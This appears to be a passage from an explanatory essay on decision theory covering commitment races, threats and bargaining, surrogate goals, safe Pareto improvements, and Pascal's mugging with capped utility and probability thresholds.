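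Evolution produces commitments that nobody can negotiate away. A poisonous frog gains nothing by sickening a predator that has already eaten it, but it can't withdraw the poison, so predators learn to leave such frogs alone. The critic accepts that some asymmetries favour the targets of threats, who could cooperate in refusing, but thinks others favour threateners. An agent that doesn't know which are stronger can't be sure that refusing will deter threats.

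### Racing to commit first

If each side wants the other to treat its policy as fixed, each has a reason to commit early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice created their options. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating and give in to credible threats themselves. Reputation usually restrains them. For example, a coward will refuse to hand over his lunch money if paying would attract more bullies. But this sometimes fails because the stakes are too high or reputation matters too little.

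In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it in time. The outcome depends on the order in which the drivers learn about each other. If both throw out their wheels before looking, it makes no difference who did it first. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what others have committed to. Adopting UDT amounts to making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo thinks agents will feel pressure to do this before they have thought much about the consequences. The pressure is greater if others can inspect the agents' thoughts, because then the agents can't bluff.

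Agents that make commitments without knowing about each other can end up in a conflict neither wanted. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but use different theories of fair bargaining to decide what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

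Suppose the two systems have to divide 100 units of fuel and get nothing unless they agree. The first can use all of it, but the second can use only 50 units. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because it divides the fuel in proportion to the most each could get. If the first has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units. Both are trying to be fair, but each regards the other's demand as bullying and has committed to punishing it.

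Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first pushes even intelligent agents to make commitments before they are wise enough to make careful ones. They would all gain by waiting and learning, but each gains by committing slightly before the others. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he argues that this may not hold for AI systems, because a person can seldom make an unbreakable commitment, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it is lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution stick. His argument is informal, and he isn't certain that the problem is serious.

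One proposed remedy is for an agent to commit before working out what the other will do, so that the other's early commitment can't influence it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now makes the weaker claim that its method might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Refusing to look protects an agent from being pushed around, but if both agents do it, they can make commitments that are disastrous together, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels.

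### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent doesn't have to choose between always refusing and always giving in. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule for the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a division of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts any offer, the offerer will give her as little as he can. If she rejects every offer below $5, she removes his reason to make unfair offers, but she gets nothing whenever somebody makes one anyway.

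Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the offerer gains nothing by making it. If he offers $4, he keeps $6 when she accepts, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average he then gets slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. The table shows the limits her probabilities must stay below.

| Offer to her | He keeps | Limit on her chance of accepting | His average at the limit | Her average at the limit |
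|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | She always accepts | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6, or 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7, or 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9, or 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

If the offerer announces that he has bound himself to offer $4, the responder still accepts at the same rate, so he gains nothing by binding himself. An offerer can use the rule too. If he thinks $5 is fair but the responder will take nothing less than $6, he can offer her $6 slightly less than five times in six and a lower amount otherwise. She then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so she has no reason to exaggerate what she is owed.

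Honest people still lose money when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose the offerer did more of the work and thinks the responder deserves $4, while she thinks she deserves $5. She rejects his offer about one time in six, and together they lose $1.67 on average. If each thinks they deserve $7, he offers her $3, and she accepts less than 3/7 of the time because she thinks his fair share is only $3. Together they then lose more than $5.71 of the $10 on average. Honest disagreement is still better than the outright war between the two AI systems, since a small disagreement leads to only a few rejections.

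Some of Yudkowsky's readers apply the rule to threats. In one version of Chicken, a driver gains 5 if only the other driver swerves and loses 1 if only she swerves. Both get nothing if both swerve, and each loses 100 if they crash. If a coin toss decides who swerves, each gets 2 on average, which they might call fair. Suppose one driver commits to going straight instead. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver gets 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver loses 3.97 on average, compared with 100 if she never swerved and 1 if she always did.

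### Threats and hard bargains

The rule gives a much harsher answer in the museum case. The burglar would have gained nothing by leaving the curator alone, so she has to make his threat lose him money on average. If she pays with probability p, he expects p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $5,000, which is negative only if p is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If he steals the painting anyway, she will almost always refuse to pay, and he will burn it.

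In Chicken, the driver can swerve nearly every time because a crash is terrible for both drivers, so even a small chance of one deters the other driver. The burglar loses little by burning the painting, so his target has to make the threat very likely to fail. The rule therefore protects what the agent cares about only when the threatener would also suffer badly from carrying out his threat. It also requires the target to know how much the threatener stands to gain and lose. If she has no idea, the rule's supporters advise her to refuse every time, as she would under a flat policy of refusal.

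The offerer who keeps $9 is driving a hard bargain, but his worst response leaves the responder where she started. The burglar will leave the curator worse off than if she had never met him. One suggestion from the forum discussions is to ask whether hearing from the other party is good or bad news. The dying hitchhiker should be glad to meet a driver who wants $1,000, even one who will drive away if she won't get the money, but the curator should be sorry to hear from the burglar.

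This test depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the parties may dispute. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will put up a fence blocking her view unless she pays him $500. He is offering a bargain if he wants the fence for privacy and would have built it anyway, but he is threatening her if he thought of it only because she would pay to stop it. She may not be able to tell which it is, and he has a reason to claim that he always wanted a fence. An agent that mistakes bargains for threats will refuse deals that would help both sides, but if it gives in to threats because it takes them for bargains, it will attract more of them.

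The critic's objection also applies to the rule itself. A target who uses fixed acceptance probabilities, whatever the reason for a threat, is also ignoring the threatener's policy, and the threatener can ignore the target's in return. Another participant in the exchange wanted to stop thinking about how to incentivise other agents and instead use a process more like negotiation, in which each side helps the other make an informed choice. That would suit the honest pair dividing $10, but the burglar has no reason to take part.

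### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing large-scale suffering, has proposed that the agent adopt a surrogate goal. This is an additional concern about something harmless, meant to make threateners target that instead of anything that matters.

Suppose the museum has an AI system handle ransom demands and builds it to treat burning a particular blank canvas as exactly as bad as burning the painting. The canvas hangs near the door, so it is slightly easier to steal. A burglar who knows this takes the canvas and demands $100,000. Suppose the system pays 70% of the time and the burglar carries out his threat the rest of the time. When burglars stole the painting, each threat cost the museum 0.7 × $100,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $370,000 on average. Now each threat costs $70,000 on average, plus a blank canvas 30% of the time. The burglar gets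 as much money as before, so he has no reason to object.

The system must pay for the canvas as readily as it would have paid for the painting, even though paying $100,000 for a blank canvas looks absurd by the museum's original values. If it refuses for that reason, burglars will go back to stealing the painting. The new concern for the canvas must also not affect any other decision, so that the system doesn't save the canvas first in a fire or spend the security budget on guarding it. And it must not attract too many more threats. If the canvas is so easy to steal that thefts rise more than fivefold, the museum will pay out more in ransoms than it saves.

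If these conditions hold, and burglars know about the canvas and believe the system cares about it, the museum does better by its original values, which have not changed. The system, however, has acquired a new motive, as an agent with pride has. But pride works by discouraging threats, while a surrogate goal limits the damage from threats that people make anyway. A surrogate goal could help a museum that never pays, because a burglar who ignores that policy and takes the canvas will burn only the canvas.

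Oesterheld and Conitzer, who devised the seller of boxes, have developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to the instructions people give their representatives that guarantees everyone at least as good a result, however the representatives would have behaved under the old instructions.

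Suppose two companies use AI agents to negotiate over a port berth. If one agent demands the berth and the other concedes, their companies get 2 and 0. If both concede, the companies share it and get 1 each. If both demand it, the companies go to court and lose 5 each. The owners agree to share the berth without going to court whenever both agents demand it, but they instruct the agents to keep treating that outcome as a loss of 5 each. The agents therefore negotiate exactly as before. If both demanded the berth in 30% of negotiations before the agreement, they still do, but each company now gets 1 in those cases instead of losing 5.

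The owners don't have to know the 30% figure or agree on who deserves the berth. If they had told the agents that a double demand was now harmless, both agents would have demanded the berth more often, and one company might have lost the advantage it had before. The guarantee depends on the agents playing the new game as they would have played the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels. The owners must also be able to check each other's instructions. The owners' values don't change, because only their agents act on the altered payoffs.

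Neither method stops an agent from losing money to threats. The museum still pays its ransoms, and a company whose agent usually conceded will keep conceding. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026, so the work is still at an early stage.

### One causal reasoner among many

Agents other than threateners can also profit by ignoring others' policies. In 2009 Wei Dai described a game with three AI players. A host has built two of them, which follow a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). One wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and neither can modify itself. A designer supplies the third, and the host's two read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets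 6 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the designer submits a system that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which will defect. Each of the host's systems is equally likely to face the other, which reasons the same way, or the CDT system. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so both cooperate. The CDT system gets 6 whenever it plays. If the designer had submitted a third system like the host's, all three would have cooperated and the designer's would have got only 5. Even a designer who follows FDT should therefore submit a CDT system.

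The host's systems are right to cooperate, because they do better by cooperating than by defecting as long as they have more than a one in five chance of meeting each other. CDT agents can take advantage of this cooperation while they are rare, but if they become too common, everyone defects.

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a tournament in which 99 agents that reason as FDT does face one CDT agent. With Dai's payoffs, the CDT agent would get 99 × 6 = 594 and each of the others 98 × 5 = 490. Yudkowsky answers that CDT itself doesn't explain the advantage, because an agent with a slightly different version of FDT would also defect and do just as well in the CDT agent's place if its choices weren't tied to those of the other 99. That agent would still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

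Yudkowsky also argues that FDT and CDT agents don't face the same situation, because the other players' choices mirror an FDT agent's choices but not a CDT agent's. He compares this to a case where a predictor bombed an orphanage two days ago if FDT's output would be to pick up a $20 bill in the street. The CDT agent takes the money and thinks the FDT agent is foolish to leave it, since the predictor has already gone. Still, Yudkowsky concedes that such cases refute the strict claim that FDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in every problem a causal decision theorist would call fair. He adds that the tournament seems fairly realistic.

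When Dai first presented his game, Yudkowsky asked whether the host's systems might defect whenever the designer submitted a CDT system, to give the designer a reason to submit something else. That would be a threat, since carrying it out would leave the host's systems with 1 instead of 2.5. The designer could ignore it and submit the CDT system anyway, and the outcome would then again depend on who had committed first. The bargaining process that Kosoy describes, in which each party gradually lowers its demands, has similar results in this game. Three identical agents all cooperate. But if one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it can end up as the only defector, and if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

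### A game in which everyone can read the rules

Dai's CDT system does well because the others can't tell when they are facing it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studies what happens when players can read each other's strategies. In each round, one player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other or takes them all. An amount v is worth ln(1 + v), so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

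Each strategy is a short text in ordinary English. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's text implies. Each of the nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 rounds. The table gives the scores of five strategies.

| Strategy | What it does as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares with anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
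| Cooperation coalition | Shares only with cooperators that aren't too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treats others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. The top three were also the only strategies for which no single alternative did at least as well against every opponent. Glass had two other language models make the same decisions, and they agreed with the first model in 79 and 78 of the 81 rounds.

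The Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with cooperators and take from Selfish, but they fight each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards takers, and Chivalry takes from the coalition because the coalition takes from Generous. Each loses about 2.76 per encounter compared with sharing. The two AI systems with different theories of fairness punish each other in the same way.

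Glass also models a population in which successful strategies become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of random starting mixtures lead to a population that includes the coalition and almost no Generous. The other 20% lead to one in which Chivalry protects Generous. Total welfare differs by only 0.3% between the two outcomes.

The model also includes authors who care only about everyone's total welfare. These altruists do more good by submitting strategies that withhold from takers than by submitting Generous, even though sharing does more good than taking in any single round. If they all submit Generous, self-interested authors respond with strategies that exploit it, and total welfare ends up lower than under seven of the eight alternatives.

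The result has limits even as a study of sharing. Glass chose the nine strategies, and players can't lie about theirs. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking both fit their rule, and the language model chose sharing because that seemed to be what the author intended. If extra money didn't become less valuable to players as they got more of it, sharing would produce no overall gain and cooperation would lose its advantage.

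The game also lacks the risk of loss that makes threats hard to refuse. A curator who refuses a burglar, for example, has to be prepared to lose the painting. In the game, a dictator who takes from Selfish gains 0.68, and Selfish can do nothing in response that it wouldn't have done anyway, so punishing bad behaviour is profitable in every round.

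## Whether resisting huge promises means caring less about large stakes

A stranger can try to get money from someone just by promising an enormous reward, without first taking anything to hold for ransom. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth betting on. Nick Bostrom published the case in 2009, building on informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a version in which the stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension.

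Suppose a donor cares only about how many lives she saves and counts every life equally. Giving $10 to a charity would save 0.002 lives on average. A stranger asks her for the $10 and promises to save a billion people by magic in return. She thinks there is a one in ten billion chance that he is telling the truth, so paying him would save 0.1 lives on average, fifty times as many as the charity.

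Her utility is unbounded, so for any number, some outcome is worth more to her. The stranger can therefore outweigh any fixed level of doubt by promising more.

Kosonen describes a case where an agent who maximises expected utility will almost certainly do badly in the long run, contrary to the common defence that such an agent will almost certainly do best. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin. On heads he will create a vast number of happy planets, and on tails everyone on Earth will be in agony until his next visit. He can make this offer 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the chance of at least one head in all those tosses is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If he promises enough planets, humanity maximises expected utility by accepting every time, and will almost certainly suffer for a billion years and get nothing.

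### Certain losses

The donor has at least a tiny chance of winning, but in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility will also accept bets that are certain to lose. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate his argument with a numerical example, in which a man values every dollar equally, however many he has. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers the man an endless list of bets on when that will happen.

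| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 | $0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 | $0.03125 |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | |

Each bet is favourable, so the man takes them all and loses $1 no matter when the coin lands tails. (If it never does, which has probability zero, he loses $1 on the first bet.) The bets' expected values add up to $2, but the whole package is worth −$1. A commenter on the forum post *Trust in Bayes* noted that this mismatch cannot arise if utilities stay within a fixed range. The prizes have to more than double from each bet to the next, and a cap on utility prevents that.

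Arntzenius and colleagues accept the arithmetic but deny that the man's values are at fault. They argue that someone who likes each bet in an infinite list need not like the whole list. He should choose among packages of bets, and any finite number of bets is better than none. They add that Ivan could split the bets into $1 stakes and sell each to a different person. Every buyer could have bounded utility and still get a favourable bet, and Ivan would be certain to make a dollar.

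This reply removes the certain loss, but the man can still be mugged. If he takes only the first twenty bets, he will almost certainly lose $1 in return for about a one-in-a-million chance of winning $3.1 million. By his own values, he should take even more bets.

An agent with unbounded utility can also lose money to a trader who makes only two offers. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Suppose the man holds a ticket for this game. Once he learns his prize, which will be finite, he would pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh ticket. In a pump of the kind Kosonen describes, a trader asks for $50 now in return for not offering that exchange later. The man pays, though he could have kept his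 ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. The objection to infinite packages doesn't help him here, although the game has infinitely many possible prizes.

### Putting a cap on utility

Suppose the donor's utility for saving n lives is instead 1,000,000 × n ÷ (n + 1,000,000). One life is worth about 1 unit and ten lives about 10, but no number of lives is worth as much as 1,000,000. At a probability of one in ten billion, the stranger's promise is therefore worth less than 0.0001 units, however many lives he names. Giving her $10 to the charity is worth 0.002 units, so she does that.

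A cap as high as 100 million would not protect her, because a large enough promise would be worth almost 0.01 units and she would pay. She would also pay under the lower cap if she thought the stranger had a one in 100 million chance of keeping his promise. But the cap does limit how much he can get from her, since 0.01 units is worth only about $50 to her.

The drawback is that she barely distinguishes between very large stakes. Saving a billion lives is worth about 999,001 units to her and saving a trillion is worth about 999,999, so she would rather save a billion people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion.

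Whether the cap changes the donor's values depends on whether it represents how good she thinks outcomes are or only her attitude to risk. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) separates how good an outcome is from the utility an agent uses to compare gambles. The donor might think that saving a trillion lives is a thousand times as good as saving a billion and still refuse the gamble out of caution. In either case, when outcomes are certain, she always prefers saving more people to saving fewer.

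A cap may also describe what people want already. A woman might refuse to give up fifty more years of life for a one in a million chance of a longer life, however long. If she maximises expected utility, no lifespan can be worth more than a million times as much to her as those fifty years, so her utility for years has a cap even if she has never thought about it. Many people would probably refuse that trade. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game in 1713, thought nobody of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play it. Bernard Williams gave the classic argument that additional years of life have only limited value.

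A formal argument also supports a cap. An agent with unbounded utility prefers any chance of playing the St. Petersburg game to any finite prize. That violates continuity, which requires some gamble that yields either the game or nothing to be worse than the prize. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms therefore imply bounded utility. But continuity is the axiom for which Gustafsson has only a near-pump, so someone with unbounded values would have less to lose by rejecting it than by rejecting the others.

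The case for capping utility is weaker when other people's lives are at stake. A person may tire of life after a million years, but the billionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first. Arntzenius and colleagues also defend unbounded preferences about one's own life. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough, and they find nothing incoherent in his preferences.

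Beckstead and Thomas point out that a cap can make the value of an act depend on distant events it cannot affect. Suppose the donor's utility function counts every good life ever lived, and she learns that a billion people once lived well in a remote galaxy. One more good life would then add about a millionth of a unit instead of a whole one. She could avoid this by counting only the lives she saves herself, but then she would care about her own record as well as about the people.

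A stranger can also threaten to torture vast numbers of people, so the donor needs a floor on her utility as well as a cap. Kosonen describes a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, many people have miserable lives if the coin lands heads, and one person gets a lollipop if it lands tails. In the second, far more people have miserable lives on heads, and two people get lollipops on tails. An agent close to its floor may prefer the second gamble for the extra lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas find floors harder to accept than caps, because further years of suffering don't seem to become any less bad.

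The kind of caution Buchak defends doesn't replace a cap on utility. Rhoda, who squares the chance of winning when she values a gamble, treats a one in ten billion chance as one in 10²⁰, but the stranger can make up for this by promising a larger reward.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent can change its decision rule to treat very small probabilities as zero while keeping its utilities the same. The donor still thinks the stranger has a one in ten billion chance of being honest, and still values a trillion lives a thousand times as much as a billion, but she leaves his promise out of her calculation.

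Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this as a solution to his own game, and later writers suggested thresholds. Kosonen reports that the Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently suggested one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person.

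In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities but doesn't have to. According to Razdan's unreviewed preprint *Bounding the Long Tail*, Smith lets the threshold for ignoring a probability vary with the decision, but requires it to be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. This stops an agent from ignoring everything, as it otherwise might in a lottery with a billion equally likely outcomes.

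Suppose a man ignores every risk below one in a million and judges each risk separately. Someone offers him a cent to accept a one in ten million risk of death, and he takes it because he treats the risk as zero. If he accepts ten million such offers, with independent risks, he earns $100,000 and has about a 63% chance of dying.

The man could judge all ten million risks together, but then he needs a rule for deciding which risks to group. If he groups everything he will face in his lifetime, he may again have to take the muggers' promises seriously. If ten thousand strangers each have a one in ten billion chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of them is honest is about one in a million. Smith's weaker principle permits, but does not require, him to take the risks of death seriously while ignoring the stranger.

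The grouping problem also arises between people. In a case from Kosonen, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration, which gives the crowd a few seconds of excitement. Suppose the crowd has 100,000 people, each with a one in ten million chance of being killed. Everyone who ignores risks below one in a million will welcome the shot. An official who uses the same threshold but considers the whole crowd sees a 1% chance that somebody will die.

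How finely an agent describes outcomes can also matter. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into billions of slightly different outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, called tail discounting. The agent lists a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and uses the extremes at either end only to break ties. It then still counts the ten happy years, because the chance of doing at least that well is 50%.

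Tail discounting doesn't prevent exploitation. A trader can place one gamble inside another to push a probability below the threshold, which leads the agent to violate independence. Suppose an agent that ignores chances below one in a million has a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. A trader says that if the ticket wins, he will offer to exchange the $100 for a one in 100,000 chance of a prize worth a trillion dollars. The agent knows it would accept, since that chance is above its threshold and worth $10 million on average. But today the overall chance of the trillion is one in ten million, so the agent ignores it. The trader offers to stay away for 50 cents. The agent pays to protect a ticket worth $1, though it could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

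A resolute agent could decline to pay and later turn down the trillion-dollar gamble, but would then have to refuse something it values at $10 million. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers several ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

The choice of threshold is also hard to justify. Razdan proposes setting it at the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, perhaps one in ten billion for a well-built AI system. If a hypothesis is less likely than that, he argues, a malfunction would always be a better explanation of any evidence for it. But this shows at most that the agent could never confirm the hypothesis, and the donor only needs to assign some probability to the stranger's promise being true for her calculation to go through.

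### Trusting larger promises less

The simplest reply to the stranger is that larger promises are less credible. The philosopher Peter Baumann argues that the probability of the stranger keeping his word should fall faster than the value of his promise rises. If the donor believes this, she can keep her values and continue to maximize expected utility, changing only her beliefs.

Being more skeptical of larger promises is often good reasoning about evidence. Many people could repay a $10 loan with $20, but very few could repay it with $20 million. A liar can promise either sum just as easily, so the larger promise is more likely to come from a liar. The donor would think so even if nobody had asked her for money.

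The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more general reason. If a vast number of people exist, they can't all control everyone else's fate, so a person should be surprised to find herself with that power. Suppose the donor first puts the chance that the stranger has the powers he claims at one in a trillion, then divides that by the number of lives he says depend on her. Whatever number he names, paying him saves a trillionth of a life on average, far less than giving the money to the charity would.

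Hanson's argument doesn't cover every mugging. Kosonen's stranger promises happy days to the person who pays, and having great power over one's own future is less surprising than having it over a trillion strangers. The penalty can also make an agent too hard to convince. If the agent starts with a probability of one in 10³⁰, a positive result from an experiment that misleads only once in a million times raises that to about one in 10²⁴. The agent would need five such results from independent experiments to reach even odds. That much doubt may be reasonable for a stranger's claim about magic, but it could keep the agent from recognising a real chance to help an enormous number of people.

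The defence becomes arbitrary when the agent lowers a probability only because the stakes would otherwise control its choice. One check is to offer the agent a small side bet on whether the stranger will deliver. If it would bet at odds of one in a billion but uses a probability of one in 10⁴⁰ when deciding whether to pay, it is ignoring the promise while claiming to disbelieve it. Setting the probability to exactly zero is worse, because no ordinary evidence could then change the agent's mind.

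It is also hard to find a general principle that lowers probabilities fast enough. Many priors favour hypotheses with short descriptions. The number 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write, so such a prior gives a promise of that many lives a far higher probability than one divided by that number.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem remains even if nobody is lying. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 0.999 probability of ten years, then for one with a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

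Because the man knows the chances, he can no longer lower the probability as the promise grows. The other approaches lead to very different results. In the table, the capped agent applies the donor's utility function to years instead of lives, and the other two agents value every year equally.

| Agent | Trades accepted | Chance of surviving the night |
|---|---|---|
| Caps its utility | 9 | 99.1% |
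| Ignores chances below one in a million | 13,808 | About one in a million |
| Maximises expected years | 50,000 | Less than one in 10²¹ |

The cap works well here because it leaves the agent with an excellent chance of living a billion years. The threshold stops the trading only when the agent is already almost certain to die.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of valuing such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be timid, so that in some cases no increase in a reward makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. It may be reckless, ranking any sure good below a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Or it may break transitivity, by ranking each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first. The proof follows the same steps as the devil's trades. If a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for a small drop in probability,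 a chain of improvements leads from a sure good to an arbitrarily small chance of a much greater one, and transitivity makes the end of the chain better than the start.

Capped utility and a fixed threshold are both timid. Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose a change makes a win save 10,000, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the exception to 998. After a thousand such changes, a win usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, but the exception saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Anyone who accepts every step must prefer the final raffle to the first. A timid agent has to reject some step in a series like this, even though a win after that step would almost certainly save ten times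 as many people, and at worst one fewer.

Reckless agents pay muggers, and they may also become preoccupied with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such an agent would prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, so its choices could depend entirely on which act gives it the best chance of reaching heaven. An agent that gives up transitivity can lose money the way Alex did to the dealer.

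A donor who favours a cap may still find it hard to rely on one. Suppose she is 99% confident that her utility should have a cap and gives a 1% chance to the view that every life counts equally. Suppose also that both views value a first life at one unit. If she weights the views by their probabilities, as she does with uncertain facts, the stranger can get her to pay by promising to save more than about two billion people. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that an agent who takes this approach and gives recklessness any credence must be reckless too. To keep her $10, the donor has to be certain of the cap or treat doubts about what matters differently from doubts about whether the stranger is lying.
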